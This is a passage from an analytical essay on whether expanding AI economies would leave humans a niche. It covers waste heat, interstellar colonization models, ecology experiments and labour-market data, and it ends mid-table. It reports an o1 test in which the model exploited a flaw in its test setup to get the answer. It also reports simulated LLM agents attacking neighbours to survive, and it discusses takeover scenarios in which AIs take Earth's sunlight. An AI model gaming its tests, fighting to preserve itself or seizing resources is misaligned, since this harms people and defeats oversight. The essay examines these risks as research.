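The last column is hypothetical, because no economy is fully automated yet. Binder took US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, assumed machines replaced all the workers, and calculated how fast the whole system could copy itself. With construction delays included, output still doubled in well under two years. The build-up would start more slowly, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again. These figures describe factories on Earth that use known methods. Nobody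 has comparable data for building solar collectors in space, so the 2070 date is much less reliable than the ones above it.

Nachtrieb and Smith get a similarly short timescale from the growth of AI's electricity demand, recently about 15 percent a year. They calculate that at this rate, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. But they apply AI's growth rate to all energy use from the start, and AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Growing at 15 percent a year, AI would need at least 28 years to reach the world's present energy use.

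### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. A planet can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more of it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple energy balance in which the temperature rises by

ΔT = T₀[(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvins, or 15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, and F is the sunlight that Earth absorbs per square metre, about 238 watts. Q is now about 0.04 watts, which is negligible next to the effect of greenhouse gases. After nine doublings, Q would be about 20 watts, enough to warm Earth by 6°C. Balbi and Lingam cite evidence that a rapid rise of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. After about twelve doublings, the warming would reach 42°C, and Earth could lose much of its liquid water.

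Nuclear fusion would not avoid this limit. Seawater contains enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, to meet the world's current energy use for 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, the deuterium would last about 680 years, but the planet would be 6°C warmer after about 210 years.

Solar power collected on the ground adds less heat, because most of that light would have turned into heat anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground or clouds would otherwise have reflected. With perfect panels, it amounts to about 30 percent of the power collected, which allows fewer than two extra doublings of power use. Power beamed down from collectors in space adds its full amount of heat.

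A growing AI economy would therefore have a good reason to move activity off the planet. But machines can probably tolerate more warming than people, crops and forests can, so the heat might make much of Earth uninhabitable for people before it seriously impaired the machines. In the patch model, this would be habitat loss for the competitor alone.

### When value grows faster than energy use

Economic value can grow faster than energy use. If output doubles every 15 years and energy use every 32, the value produced per unit of energy doubles about every 28 years. A new medicine or better software can be worth a great deal while using little power, so new markets could keep opening after energy use levels off.

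Binder measures physical output rather than GDP. When machines make everything, including more machines, goods become so cheap that their total price is a poor guide to how much the machines are building. An economy could then fill a lot of land with factories while its GDP grew much more slowly than its physical output.

Whether a fixed supply of energy is enough depends on what the agents want. An agent that wants income might do well on it for a long time, but one that wants more computation, or more copies of itself, would have to rely on better efficiency, which is also limited. Ten H100 chips, the low estimate of what it takes to match a human brain, draw about 350 times as much power as the brain does. Closing that gap would allow eight or nine doublings of computing with no extra energy, which an agent doubling its computing every year would use up within a decade.

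### Why the speed of light slows growth

Other stars could supply more energy, but agents have to reach them first. If settlers spread out in every direction at a steady speed v, then after t years they occupy a sphere with volume

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

The amount of new space they gain each year keeps rising. As a fraction of what they already hold, however, it is

(dV/dt)/V = 3/t

Faster ships give the settlers a bigger sphere but not a higher growth rate, because the speed cancels out. Growth is 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years, and it eventually falls below any fixed threshold. It would fall below 5 percent, the threshold from the patch model's invented rates, after 60 years. In a flat disc of stars like the Milky Way, growth would slow further, from 3/t to 2/t, once the settlers had filled the disc's thickness.

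Agents that grow at a constant rate r and spread outward at a maximum speed v run out of room when the sphere they occupy reaches a radius of 3v/r. At the speed of light and 1 percent annual growth, that radius is 300 light-years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes a calculation by McInnes, who called this boundary the "light cage." He found that a population starting from a sphere the size of Earth would reach it in about 8,000 years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the radius shrinks to 3 light-years, but the time falls only to about 6,700 years. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) estimates a similar distance, about 230 to 330 light-years, from recent rates of human population growth. An economy that doubled every year would reach its limit at 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to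 the nearest star.

An important difference from the patch model is where new patches appear. In the model they appear all over the landscape, within the competitor's reach, but in space they are all at the edge, and the agents who already live there will usually reach them first. A fast colonizer at the edge could keep finding empty ground even when the settled region as a whole was hardly growing. But most agents would not live at the edge. After a thousand years of steady expansion, only 0.3 percent of the settled region would have been settled within the past year.

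### Life at the edge and behind it

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what sort of agent ends up in each place. He imagined colonists who send craft called "seeds" to "oases", such as stars, that lie far apart in nearly empty space. A seed that lands on an unoccupied oasis builds up industry there and then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it.

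Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. Each colony then founds N/A new ones on average. If colonies at the edge founded more than one each, some could launch a little sooner, found fewer new colonies and still not die out. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. This stops only when colonists at the edge are moving as fast as they can with N/A equal to 1.

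Suppose one seed in a hundred survives. A colony that waits 100 years and launches 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies, while one that leaves after 60 years with 100 seeds founds one. The second strategy still stays ahead, because it moves on 40 years sooner in every generation. Life at the edge is therefore hard, even though there is always empty ground ahead. Colonists there devote almost nothing to comfort, and they use up each oasis without caring what happens to it after they leave.

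Colonists who fall behind find the best oases already taken and are more likely to arrive at one that is occupied. In Hanson's 2008 account, they respond by staying longer at each oasis and sending out more seeds, which travel more slowly and less far. They also invest more in watching their rivals, in defence and in fighting. This slows them down, so they fall even further behind.

Hanson's model counts against the idea that an open frontier keeps expansionists away from settled places. Its frontier stays open as long as the wave of expansion continues, yet the agents behind it still prepare to fight over settled places. Earth, where the expansion begins, would be as far behind the frontier as any place could be.

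The eventual state of the region behind the edge depends on whether any colonists stay. If they all keep chasing the edge, the wave leaves behind abandoned colonies and any resources that were too slow to exploit, much as a wildfire burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. People might be able to live on these leftovers, though the sunlight and metals near Earth don't look slow to exploit. If even a few colonists stay, they can develop their own oases, resettle the empty ones nearby and fill the region again.

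Hanson sees at least a 5 percent chance that these assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. He assumes, among other things, that nearly everyone shares technology that has almost stopped improving, and that colonists are too far apart to coordinate. An early AI economy around the Sun would meet neither condition. The model is less useful as a prediction than as an explanation of how selection can reward speed over numbers or comfort.

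### Whether people could defend a settled Earth

Colonists who stay behind are safe in Hanson's model because he assumes that defending even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it. An invader has to carry everything across a huge distance, while the defender can draw on the whole oasis.

There are physical reasons to think defenders could have the advantage between distant stars or galaxies. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that invaders need to slow down when they arrive and can't count on anyone there to help them. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, the launcher has to accelerate ten tonnes instead of one. Long-range weapons don't need to brake, but they can miss targets that move. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of a laser fired from the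 Andromeda galaxy at the Milky Way. The attackers would see a target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could still hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that kept changing course.

Almost none of this helps people facing advanced AI on Earth. The AI would already be running in data centres here, so it wouldn't have to cross a desert of empty space. It might also have much better technology than the defenders, whereas Hanson assumes that both sides have about the same. A planet also can't dodge long-range weapons. Hanson accepts that these might be cheap, and argues only that they would destroy an oasis without capturing its resources, which wouldn't protect the people living there.

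An AI might not need to attack. It could buy land, as in the example of the landowners who sell piece by piece, or build collectors closer to the Sun and take the light before it reached Earth. To protect that sunlight, people would have to defend a region of space far larger than the planet.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers three ways to avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen: a strong defensive advantage, a world government, and very strong coordination between separate powers. Any one of them might be enough. If nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail. If each had a 50 percent chance of failing, even after the earlier ones had failed, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 12.5 percent.

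Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some hunter-gatherers kept their way of life while farmers displaced others on the continents. Farmers could not reach the most isolated islands for a long time, but better ships eventually ended this protection. Assadi suggests that space might provide more durable isolation, since in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other. People would need to survive until then, and Assadi leaves open whether the most advanced technology will favour defence.

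### Would AIs move out and leave Earth alone?

In *The Limits to AIs*, a 2026 essay written with the AI model Claude, Ugo Bardi expects space to separate AIs from people peacefully. On Earth, the two would compete for land, because AIs need solar panels and people need farms. Bardi compares this to trees and grass competing for light. Grass survives above the treeline, where trees can't grow, and he thinks an "AI treeline" could protect people in a similar way.

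The argument is that AIs would put most of their solar panels in space, because a panel in space near Earth receives 1,360 watts per square metre all the time, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. They would also get many of their minerals from the Moon, Mars and asteroids, since lifting material out of Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy. On the ground, panels do best in deserts, where few people live. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is poor for panels but reasonably good for people.

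Even in this hopeful version, people lose a great deal. AIs keep part of the equatorial region and mine what remains of Earth's minerals, while a smaller human population lives in the temperate and polar regions with less advanced technology. (Bardi gives the AIs the equator for its sunshine, although the essay also lists wet tropical forests among the worst places for panels.)

#### What transport costs would have to be

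While panels are scarce, an agent will put each one wherever it earns the most for its cost. Orbit beats a good desert site if a panel in orbit costs less than about seven times as much as one on the ground. It beats a site where clouds halve the sunlight if the panel costs less than about fourteen times as much. Between those two figures, AIs would use deserts first, then orbit, then cloudy farmland, much as Bardi suggests. But once panels are plentiful, an agent that always wants more can use every site that earns back the cost of its panels. That might easily include cloudy farmland, where panels earn less but still earn something.

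Earth's gravity may not protect its minerals for long either. A kilogram needs about 63 megajoules to escape from Earth. In space, a solar array that weighs 5 kilograms per square metre and turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would produce that much energy per kilogram in about two weeks. Even if the rocket wasted 95 percent of its energy, the array would generate the energy used to launch it in about nine months. Launching is expensive today for other reasons, but an AI economy with cheap rockets and plenty of energy could take what it wanted from Earth.

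#### The $77 that a billionaire keeps

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued against the general idea that AIs will spare Earth because space is big, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light, and an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up that share to keep Earth lit. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. An AI that doesn't care about people would gain a little by taking the light and lose nothing it values. Trade doesn't change this, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could earn enough to outbid the AI for their sunlight.

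Yudkowsky also argues that developers will keep producing AIs that seek more resources. If a company built one that wandered off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would treat it as a failure and build another. As evidence, he describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer system that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup, started the system itself and got the answer it needed. This is good evidence that training for hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that such systems will want unlimited resources, since o1 was pursuing a task with a definite end.

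Bardi and Yudkowsky disagree less about the physics than about what AIs will value. Bardi suggests that AIs might want organic compounds from Earth's living things, and so might keep the climate stable. In a part Bardi calls highly speculative, the essay ends by predicting that advanced minds will be merciful. But if AIs have either motive, that motive is the main thing protecting people, and the size of the solar system only makes it easier to act on.

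#### Caring a little

Human survival would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even slight concern for people could matter. An agent might refuse to give up a tenth of its resources to keep humans alive but agree to give up a billionth. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* agrees that completely indifferent AIs wouldn't spare Earth, but points to an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AIs might care a little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might be enough to make AIs care this much, just as people probably wouldn't want to wipe out an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses.

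Yudkowsky replies that an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to act on that concern. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food would take far more. But by the same figures, slight concern might not save the settled human niche, because an AI could keep everyone alive in a small, efficient enclosure and use the rest of the planet for something else.

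### When sparing people is cheap

The amount an AI economy would lose by sparing people would change enormously over time. Once it could collect nearly all the Sun's light, it would lose very little by leaving Earth its share. If the economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about a fiftieth of a second. A real swarm of collectors couldn't leave a gap that let through only Earth's sunlight, so the actual loss would be larger, but it could still be tiny.

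In the early years, nearly all industry would be on Earth. Agents using fusion or fossil fuel would have to stop after about six doublings to keep warming from waste heat to one degree. A rival that continued to twelve would have about fifty times as much energy. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes such a danger, in which several AIs race to build industry, can't coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share of their resources by keeping people alive. In those conditions, even AIs that cared somewhat about people might not protect them. Keeping people alive would take a smaller share of resources if industry in space grew large before Earth became crowded, so the order of these events could matter more than the size of space.

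Hanson's 1998 model suggests that colonists might not leave for other stars until late. In the cases he could solve, they do best by waiting until growth at home slows. If investments at home double every year, they grow about twentyfold in the 4.3 years that light takes to reach the nearest star, so sending them there means giving up a lot of growth. Colonists following this strategy would leave the solar system only when its best opportunities were running out and competition for the rest was getting worse. The Moon is only days away, so this reason for delay hardly applies there.

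#### How much speed humane colonizers lose

Concern for others might be almost no disadvantage in a long competition to colonize space. In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman compared two civilizations that start colonizing at the same time. The "Locusts" care only about spreading, while the "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with people leading good lives. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they have claimed as much as they can reach, then turn their resources to welfare.

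The Eudaimonians' probes would need to carry extra instructions about what to do later. Shulman guesses that these might take up a billionth of the data on board and slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a gap far smaller than the effects of chance. The Locusts would win over an infinite distance, but the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach, too few for such a small handicap to matter. Error-correcting codes could also keep the probes' goals from drifting as they copied themselves.

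Hanson replied in the comments that this could work if the colonizers were patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else until they were too far behind the edge to affect it. He wrote that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

Selection for speed therefore need not eliminate humane values. But the Eudaimonians succeed by postponing what they care about, and people living on Earth during the first few doublings couldn't wait. To protect them, humane agents would have to accept a real disadvantage early on or agree with their rivals on limits that applied to everyone.

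## Experiments with microbes and simulated AI agents

Bacteria go through many generations in a few days, so researchers can build a small landscape, control how it empties and refills, and see which species survive. When one species competes better and the other spreads faster, the results mostly agree with the patch models. But some of the faster spreaders survived by blocking the better competitor's way, and in several experiments disturbance reduced the number of species. Unlike bacteria, language-model agents can plan to take over a rival's patch when they run out of empty ones, and researchers have put them in simulated worlds where food is either plentiful or missing.

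### Two strains on plastic plates

In *Competition-colonization dynamics in experimental bacterial metacommunities*, Livingston, Matias and colleagues (2012) recreated the patch model with plastic plates. Each plate had 96 wells of liquid food, which served as the patches. The researchers put one strain of *Pseudomonas* bacteria, a strong competitor, in half the wells and another, a colonizer, in the rest. Every 24 hours, up to ten times, they seeded a new plate of fresh food with both strains, according to how common each had become on the old one. Whenever both strains landed in the same well, the competitor took it over.

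The researchers controlled how fast each strain spread by diluting it, since a more dilute strain reached fewer wells. They tried 14 combinations on 42 plates. The colonizer quickly died out when it had little or no advantage in spreading. The competitor died out when the colonizer's advantage was very large, and both died out when both spread too slowly. Both survived most often when the advantage was moderate.

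The model was least reliable where it predicted coexistence. In half of those cases one strain died out, the colonizer four times and the competitor twice. The researchers' simulations suggested that the small size of the plates did not fully explain these extinctions. Colonization rates also varied from one transfer to the next, partly because dilution is inexact. An economy could have a similar problem if openings were frequent enough on average but scarce for a few years in a row.

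In a second experiment, with 18 plates, Livingston and colleagues cut both strains' colonization rates by 70 or 90 percent, as if the patches had become harder to reach. Their version of the patch model predicts the effect. If an average of x cells lands in each well, the chance that a well receives at least one is 1 − e^(−x). Let R₁ be the average number of competitor cells that would land in each new well if the competitor had held the whole of the old plate, and let R₂ be the same number for the colonizer. The competitor's share p₁ then settles where

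p₁ = 1 − e^(−R₁p₁)

and the colonizer can persist only if

R₂(1 − p₁) > 1

The table shows what this gives for invented starting values of R₁ = 5 and R₂ = 20.

| Colonization rates | Competitor's share of wells | Colonizer's share of wells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 99% | 0% |
| Cut by 70 percent | 58% | 37% |
| Cut by 90 percent | 0% | 80% |

In the real experiment too, the 70 percent cut helped the two strains coexist, and the 90 percent cut drove the competitor extinct. Some of these changes took several transfers to appear, which the researchers interpret as a sign of extinction debt.

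This is good evidence that a strong competitor can be the first to suffer when patches become harder to reach. The researchers supplied a fresh plate every day in both experiments, so they did not test what happens when new patches stop coming.

Coexistence also tended to lower a plate's output, because a well of competitors held about nine times as many cells as a well of colonizers. If AI firms were the more productive side of an economy, leaving room for people might likewise lower total output, and somebody would have to be willing to accept that.

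### Colonizers that block the way

Wetherington, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities*, let bacteria spread on their own through chips with rows of 85 tiny chambers joined by corridors. *E. coli* entered at one end and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* at the other. *E. coli* spread along the row first. *P. aeruginosa* followed in a dense front, and 12 hours after the start it made up about 80 percent of the bacteria in the chambers. By 48 hours its share had fallen to about 65 percent, averaged over 72 rows. In well-mixed flasks, *P. aeruginosa* had taken over completely after 36 hours, even when *E. coli* started with ten times as many cells.

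Nobody emptied any chambers during those two days. *E. coli* survived partly because it formed clumps in the corridors, which delayed *P. aeruginosa* or cut it off from parts of the row. Two days may be too short to show which species would eventually win. Bacteria in these chips also sometimes leave chambers on their own, so some turnover may still have occurred. Even so, the result weakens the claim that a colonizer needs a steady supply of new patches, because one that arrives first may be able to make itself hard to reach. An AI firm could similarly enter a market early and sign long contracts with the suppliers that a later rival would need.

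The trade-off doesn't require large physical differences. *Competition-dispersal tradeoff ecologically differentiates recently speciated marine bacterioplankton populations* (Yawata, Menolascina and colleagues, 2014) compares two populations of ocean bacteria that had only recently diverged. They had very similar genes, could live on much the same food and swam at about the same speed. Both feed on short-lived drifting particles. One population attaches to a particle and grows into a film on it, while the other quickly detects new particles and swims towards them. Yawata and colleagues infer that the swimmers can make better use of short-lived particles.

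The bacteria seem to differ mainly in how they spend their time, since a cell that has settled on one particle isn't swimming to the next. Software could face a similar trade-off, because a computer that is busy in one market can't work in another at the same moment. But a firm with enough computers can run some copies of its agent in the old market and others in the new one, so this trade-off would matter only while computing was scarce.

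Competitors can also change colonization rates, which basic patch models treat as fixed. Jeganmohan, Tucker and Cadotte (2014), in *Colonization Rates in a Metacommunity Altered by Competition*, tested four microscopic species and found that two of them reached new patches sooner when a competitor was present. One was already good at spreading, and the other was the slowest of the four. Competition may therefore make some colonizers spread faster, which would help them while empty patches remained but also fill those patches sooner.

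### When disturbance doesn't help

Experiments with more species have given mixed results, partly because disturbance can empty some patches or damage all of them at once. Violle, Pu and Jiang (2009) exposed 11 species of bacteria-eating protists (single-celled organisms) to sound waves at 11 strengths. They first tested how much disturbance each species could survive alone, then how each pair competed without disturbance. They found a clear trade-off, in which weak competitors survived strong disturbance that wiped out the best competitors. Given this trade-off, the intermediate disturbance hypothesis predicts the greatest variety at intermediate strengths.

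When all 11 species lived together, the number that survived instead fell steadily as disturbance increased. Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Role of Competition in Disturbed Ecosystems* (2010) reports that this part of the experiment used 55 containers and lasted five months. Several species could withstand the strongest disturbance on their own, yet the most tolerant ones disappeared early from the mixed communities. Disturbance had made their populations so small that even a little competition could eliminate them.

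The sound waves hit each whole container, and nothing could move in from outside. They thinned out every species without clearing any space that a colonizer could reach first. This is more like a recession that hits every industry than a new product that makes one old product obsolete. A recession weakens established firms, but it may weaken newcomers so much that they fail before they can benefit from this.

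In *Explaining Species Diversity By Linking Local and Large Scale Processes*, Cadotte (2006) disturbed individual communities within linked groups, using 13 microscopic species. The stronger competitors among them tended to be weaker colonizers. The number of species in a single community fell as disturbance became more frequent, but the number across a whole group was highest at an intermediate frequency. Similarly, someone studying a single market might conclude that turnover only destroys businesses, even while it adds variety to the economy as a whole. In Cadotte's simulations, more disturbance increased local variety if most species were good colonizers and reduced it if most were good competitors.

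Emptying whole patches doesn't always help either. In *Disturbance and diversity at two spatial scales*, Limberger and Wickham (2011) kept four species of ciliates, a kind of protist, in groups of four linked basins for eight weeks. In the harshest treatment, they replaced two of the four basins every week with fresh ones containing food but no ciliates. Variety fell, and two species quickly came close to extinction.

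One of those two, *Paramecium caudatum*, was among the fastest to reach an empty basin. *Competition–colonization trade-offs in a ciliate model community* (Limberger and Wickham, 2011) reports that it arrived in less than two days, but its population then grew only about a third as fast as the fastest-growing species. It probably couldn't build up its numbers before the next replacement, two weeks after the last. The first firm into a market could fail in the same way if the market closes before the firm has grown enough to pay for its next move.

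The same measurements help explain why disturbance had no benefit. Limberger and Wickham found no significant relationship between competing well and colonizing well across six ciliate species. The weakest competitor was also the slowest colonizer, taking about nine days to reach an empty basin, so new openings gave it no advantage over stronger rivals.

Other experiments matched the theory more closely. In *Active colonization dynamics and diversity patterns are influenced by dendritic network connectivity*, all seven species survived in networks of linked containers, although such species had eliminated one another in single containers in earlier experiments. Some strong competitors colonized slowly, and several weak ones colonized much faster. Engelmoer and Rozen (2009), in *Fitness Trade-Offs Modify Community Composition Under Contrasting Disturbance Regimes*, found the greatest variety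 of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* types at intermediate frequencies of disturbance.

### Language-model agents with plenty of food and with none

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a version of Sugarscape, a simulated world from the 1990s in which agents compete for resources on a grid. Each agent used energy at every step and died when it ran out. A food source provided 50 units of energy. An agent could give energy to a neighbour, spend 150 units to create a new agent, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions gave the agents no goal, not even to survive.

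In one run with plentiful food, agents based on GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially for 200 steps, though the researchers had switched off attacking and sharing. They allowed both in a set of 1,000-step runs, where agents could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them. GPT-4o agents shared a lot and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to attack more when they shared less. GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little, often tried to reproduce and didn't attack.

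Once the GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, they mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. This looks a little like the difference between bounded and expansionist agents, although the researchers hadn't given either model a goal of that kind.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated the test with an extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or with sharing.

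| Model | Attack | Sharing | Attack, told it is a game | Sharing, told it is a game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked in these trials, even though both agents were about to die. An attack could have extended an agent's life by only about twenty steps, since there was nothing to eat afterwards. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger ones, never attacked.

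The samples are also small. The percentages, and the variation in how often agents shared, are consistent with six trials per condition. That would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard instructions and in one of six with the extra sentence. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

The results also don't show that attacks become more common as food runs out. The runs with plentiful food had many agents and the run without food had two, so the number of agents changed along with the food supply. No run had an intermediate amount of food.

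#### How the instructions may have shaped the attacks

The simulated world made attacking easy. The instructions allowed agents to "attack and kill" others for their energy, listed no penalty and mentioned no way to defend against an attack. In preliminary tests, Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack" alone, so the word "kill" probably wasn't decisive. But the prompts also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings" and listed its parent, its descendants and anyone who had attacked it. A model trained on human stories might respond to all this by playing a creature fighting for its life.

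Masumori and Ikegami see the drop in GPT-4o's attacks under the game sentence as a sign that its attacks without that sentence reflected a real survival instinct. If the drop is real, it could equally well mean that the model infers from a few words what character it should play.

Without a goal, the agents often didn't try to expand. One agent had 343 units of energy, ten food sources in view and enough room in the population to reproduce, yet it chose to stay put. Its neighbours could have gained more by killing it than by eating six food sources. The agents' restraint when food was plentiful therefore can't be explained by a lack of gain from attacking. Agents told to gather as much energy as possible might not have shown that restraint.

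In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure from beyond a poison area that would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in every trial, while GPT-4o tried in only a third. This suggests that, for some models, an explicit task can outweigh any tendency to preserve themselves. All eight models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released much more capable ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

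*When artificial agents begin to outperform us* describes a simulation in which agents followed simple rules instead of using language models. They acted as cooperators, defectors, free riders or "super-reciprocators". Cooperation lasted only when resources were at least 6 on the simulation's own scale. The threshold depends on rules the programmer chose, so it can't be converted into an amount of land or energy, but the result illustrates how scarcity can undermine cooperation.

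### A closing frontier next to settled ground

Microbes are better suited than simulated agents to testing whether coexistence depends on openings, because researchers can repeat an experiment on dozens of plates and count the survivors. Simulated agents can switch from gathering food to killing a neighbour in a single step, the change of strategy that matters most for people. But their world is tiny and has no property, courts or police.

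None of these experiments combines a closing frontier, a group that already holds its own ground, and a second group that can choose whether to take that ground. The chips in Wetherington and colleagues' experiments have a limited number of chambers that gradually fill, but both species enter from outside and neither can choose a new goal. In Masumori and Ikegami's trials without food, the frontier is completely closed, but the two agents run on the same model and start with the same energy, so neither represents a settled group.

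Researchers could run the missing experiment in a simulated world much like Masumori and Ikegami's. One group of agents would start on ground where food regrows and would need only a fixed amount of energy to meet its goal. The other would start on open ground outside that area, with instructions to gather as much energy as possible. The researchers would then reduce the food on the open ground in steps and record when the second group began attacking the first. Attacks that began only when the open ground was nearly bare would support the idea that a frontier protects settled groups, while attacks that began when food there was still plentiful would count against it. Repeating the runs with different penalties for attacking would show whether rules could prevent attacks after the frontier had closed.

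## Economic records of new work, new products and displaced firms

Economic records cover more people and more time than any experiment, but nobody collected them to find out whether new niches keep opening. The most detailed records, which are American, suggest that new kinds of work appeared at a fairly steady rate from the 1930s until the arrival of generative AI, while new firms and new products became less important to growth.

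### Counting new kinds of work

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and coders look up each answer in an index of roughly 30,000 job titles. When coders keep finding a title that matches no entry, managers at the Census Bureau decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of this index up to 2018 and picked out the added titles that seemed to describe new activities. It counted "Airplane designer" (added in 1950) and "Technician, wind turbine" (2010), but left out "Software applications developer" because the index already had software developers.

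Some of these activities were older than their titles. "Sommelier", for example, was added to the index only in 2010 because sommeliers had previously been too rare to list separately from other restaurant staff. A new title may therefore appear only once a small niche has grown large enough to support many specialists.

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. Published census data don't give the number of people with each title, so the researchers assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5 percent of its workers as doing new work.

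The 60 percent figure is probably too high. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) used workers' own descriptions of their jobs in confidential survey records and found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The earlier method would have given about a third. The overestimate may be smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s, which have had longer to attract workers. The 18.3 percent figure may be a little low, because the researchers counted doubtful matches as old work.

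The same researchers found that 7.2 percent of workers in 1950 had jobs introduced since 1930. That is 3.6 percentage points per decade, compared with about 3.7 in the recent period. The comparison is rough because employment in new job titles doesn't grow evenly and the Census Bureau updated its index very little in 1990 and 2010. But it shows no sign that new work was running out.

The index is much less useful for measuring what work disappeared, because the Census Bureau doesn't systematically remove obsolete titles. Other records show that old work can disappear quickly. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical telephone switching in one American city after another, and the number of operators in each city fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade. The number of ways to earn a living could therefore grow or shrink while new titles steadily appear.

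### What makes new work appear

In the 2024 study, Autor and colleagues also compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled what workers produce. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor counts as automation because it resembles the tasks of mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation because it resembles the service nail technicians sell.

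New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmentation patents. Occupations with more automation patents lost jobs, and those patents didn't predict new titles. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only the changes in patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which is some evidence that the inventions caused the changes in work.

Automation was associated with greater job losses in 1980–2018 than in 1940–1980, but augmentation was not associated with greater job gains. If that continued, people could end up worse off even while new work appeared at its usual rate. The researchers warn against a firm conclusion, because their scores are better for ranking occupations by exposure than for measuring how much automation took place. But workers' share of American national income fell by about a tenth after the early 2000s, as one would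 expect if automation had been outpacing new work.

The kind of new work also changed. Before 1980, much of it was in factory and office jobs that paid average wages. Since then, most has been in well-paid professions, with a smaller part in low-paid services. People without a college degree could therefore have faced a closing frontier in average-paid work while graduates found plenty of openings.

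New work depends on demand as well as invention. New titles appeared more slowly in occupations that faced competition from Chinese imports. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties. By 1950, the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in similar counties without the factories, although there had been no difference in 1940. The effect is modest next to the national figure of 7.2 percent, but it suggests that government spending can create openings. If AI-run firms did most of the spending in an economy, new work would presumably grow around what those firms bought.

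#### A wage premium that fades

In the 2026 study, Autor and colleagues found that people in new work earned about 1.8 percent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The table breaks this premium down by when the job title appeared. The figures are pay differences during 2011–2023 relative to jobs that already existed in 1970.

| When the title appeared | All new work | Linked to new technology | Other new work |
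| --- | --- | --- | --- |
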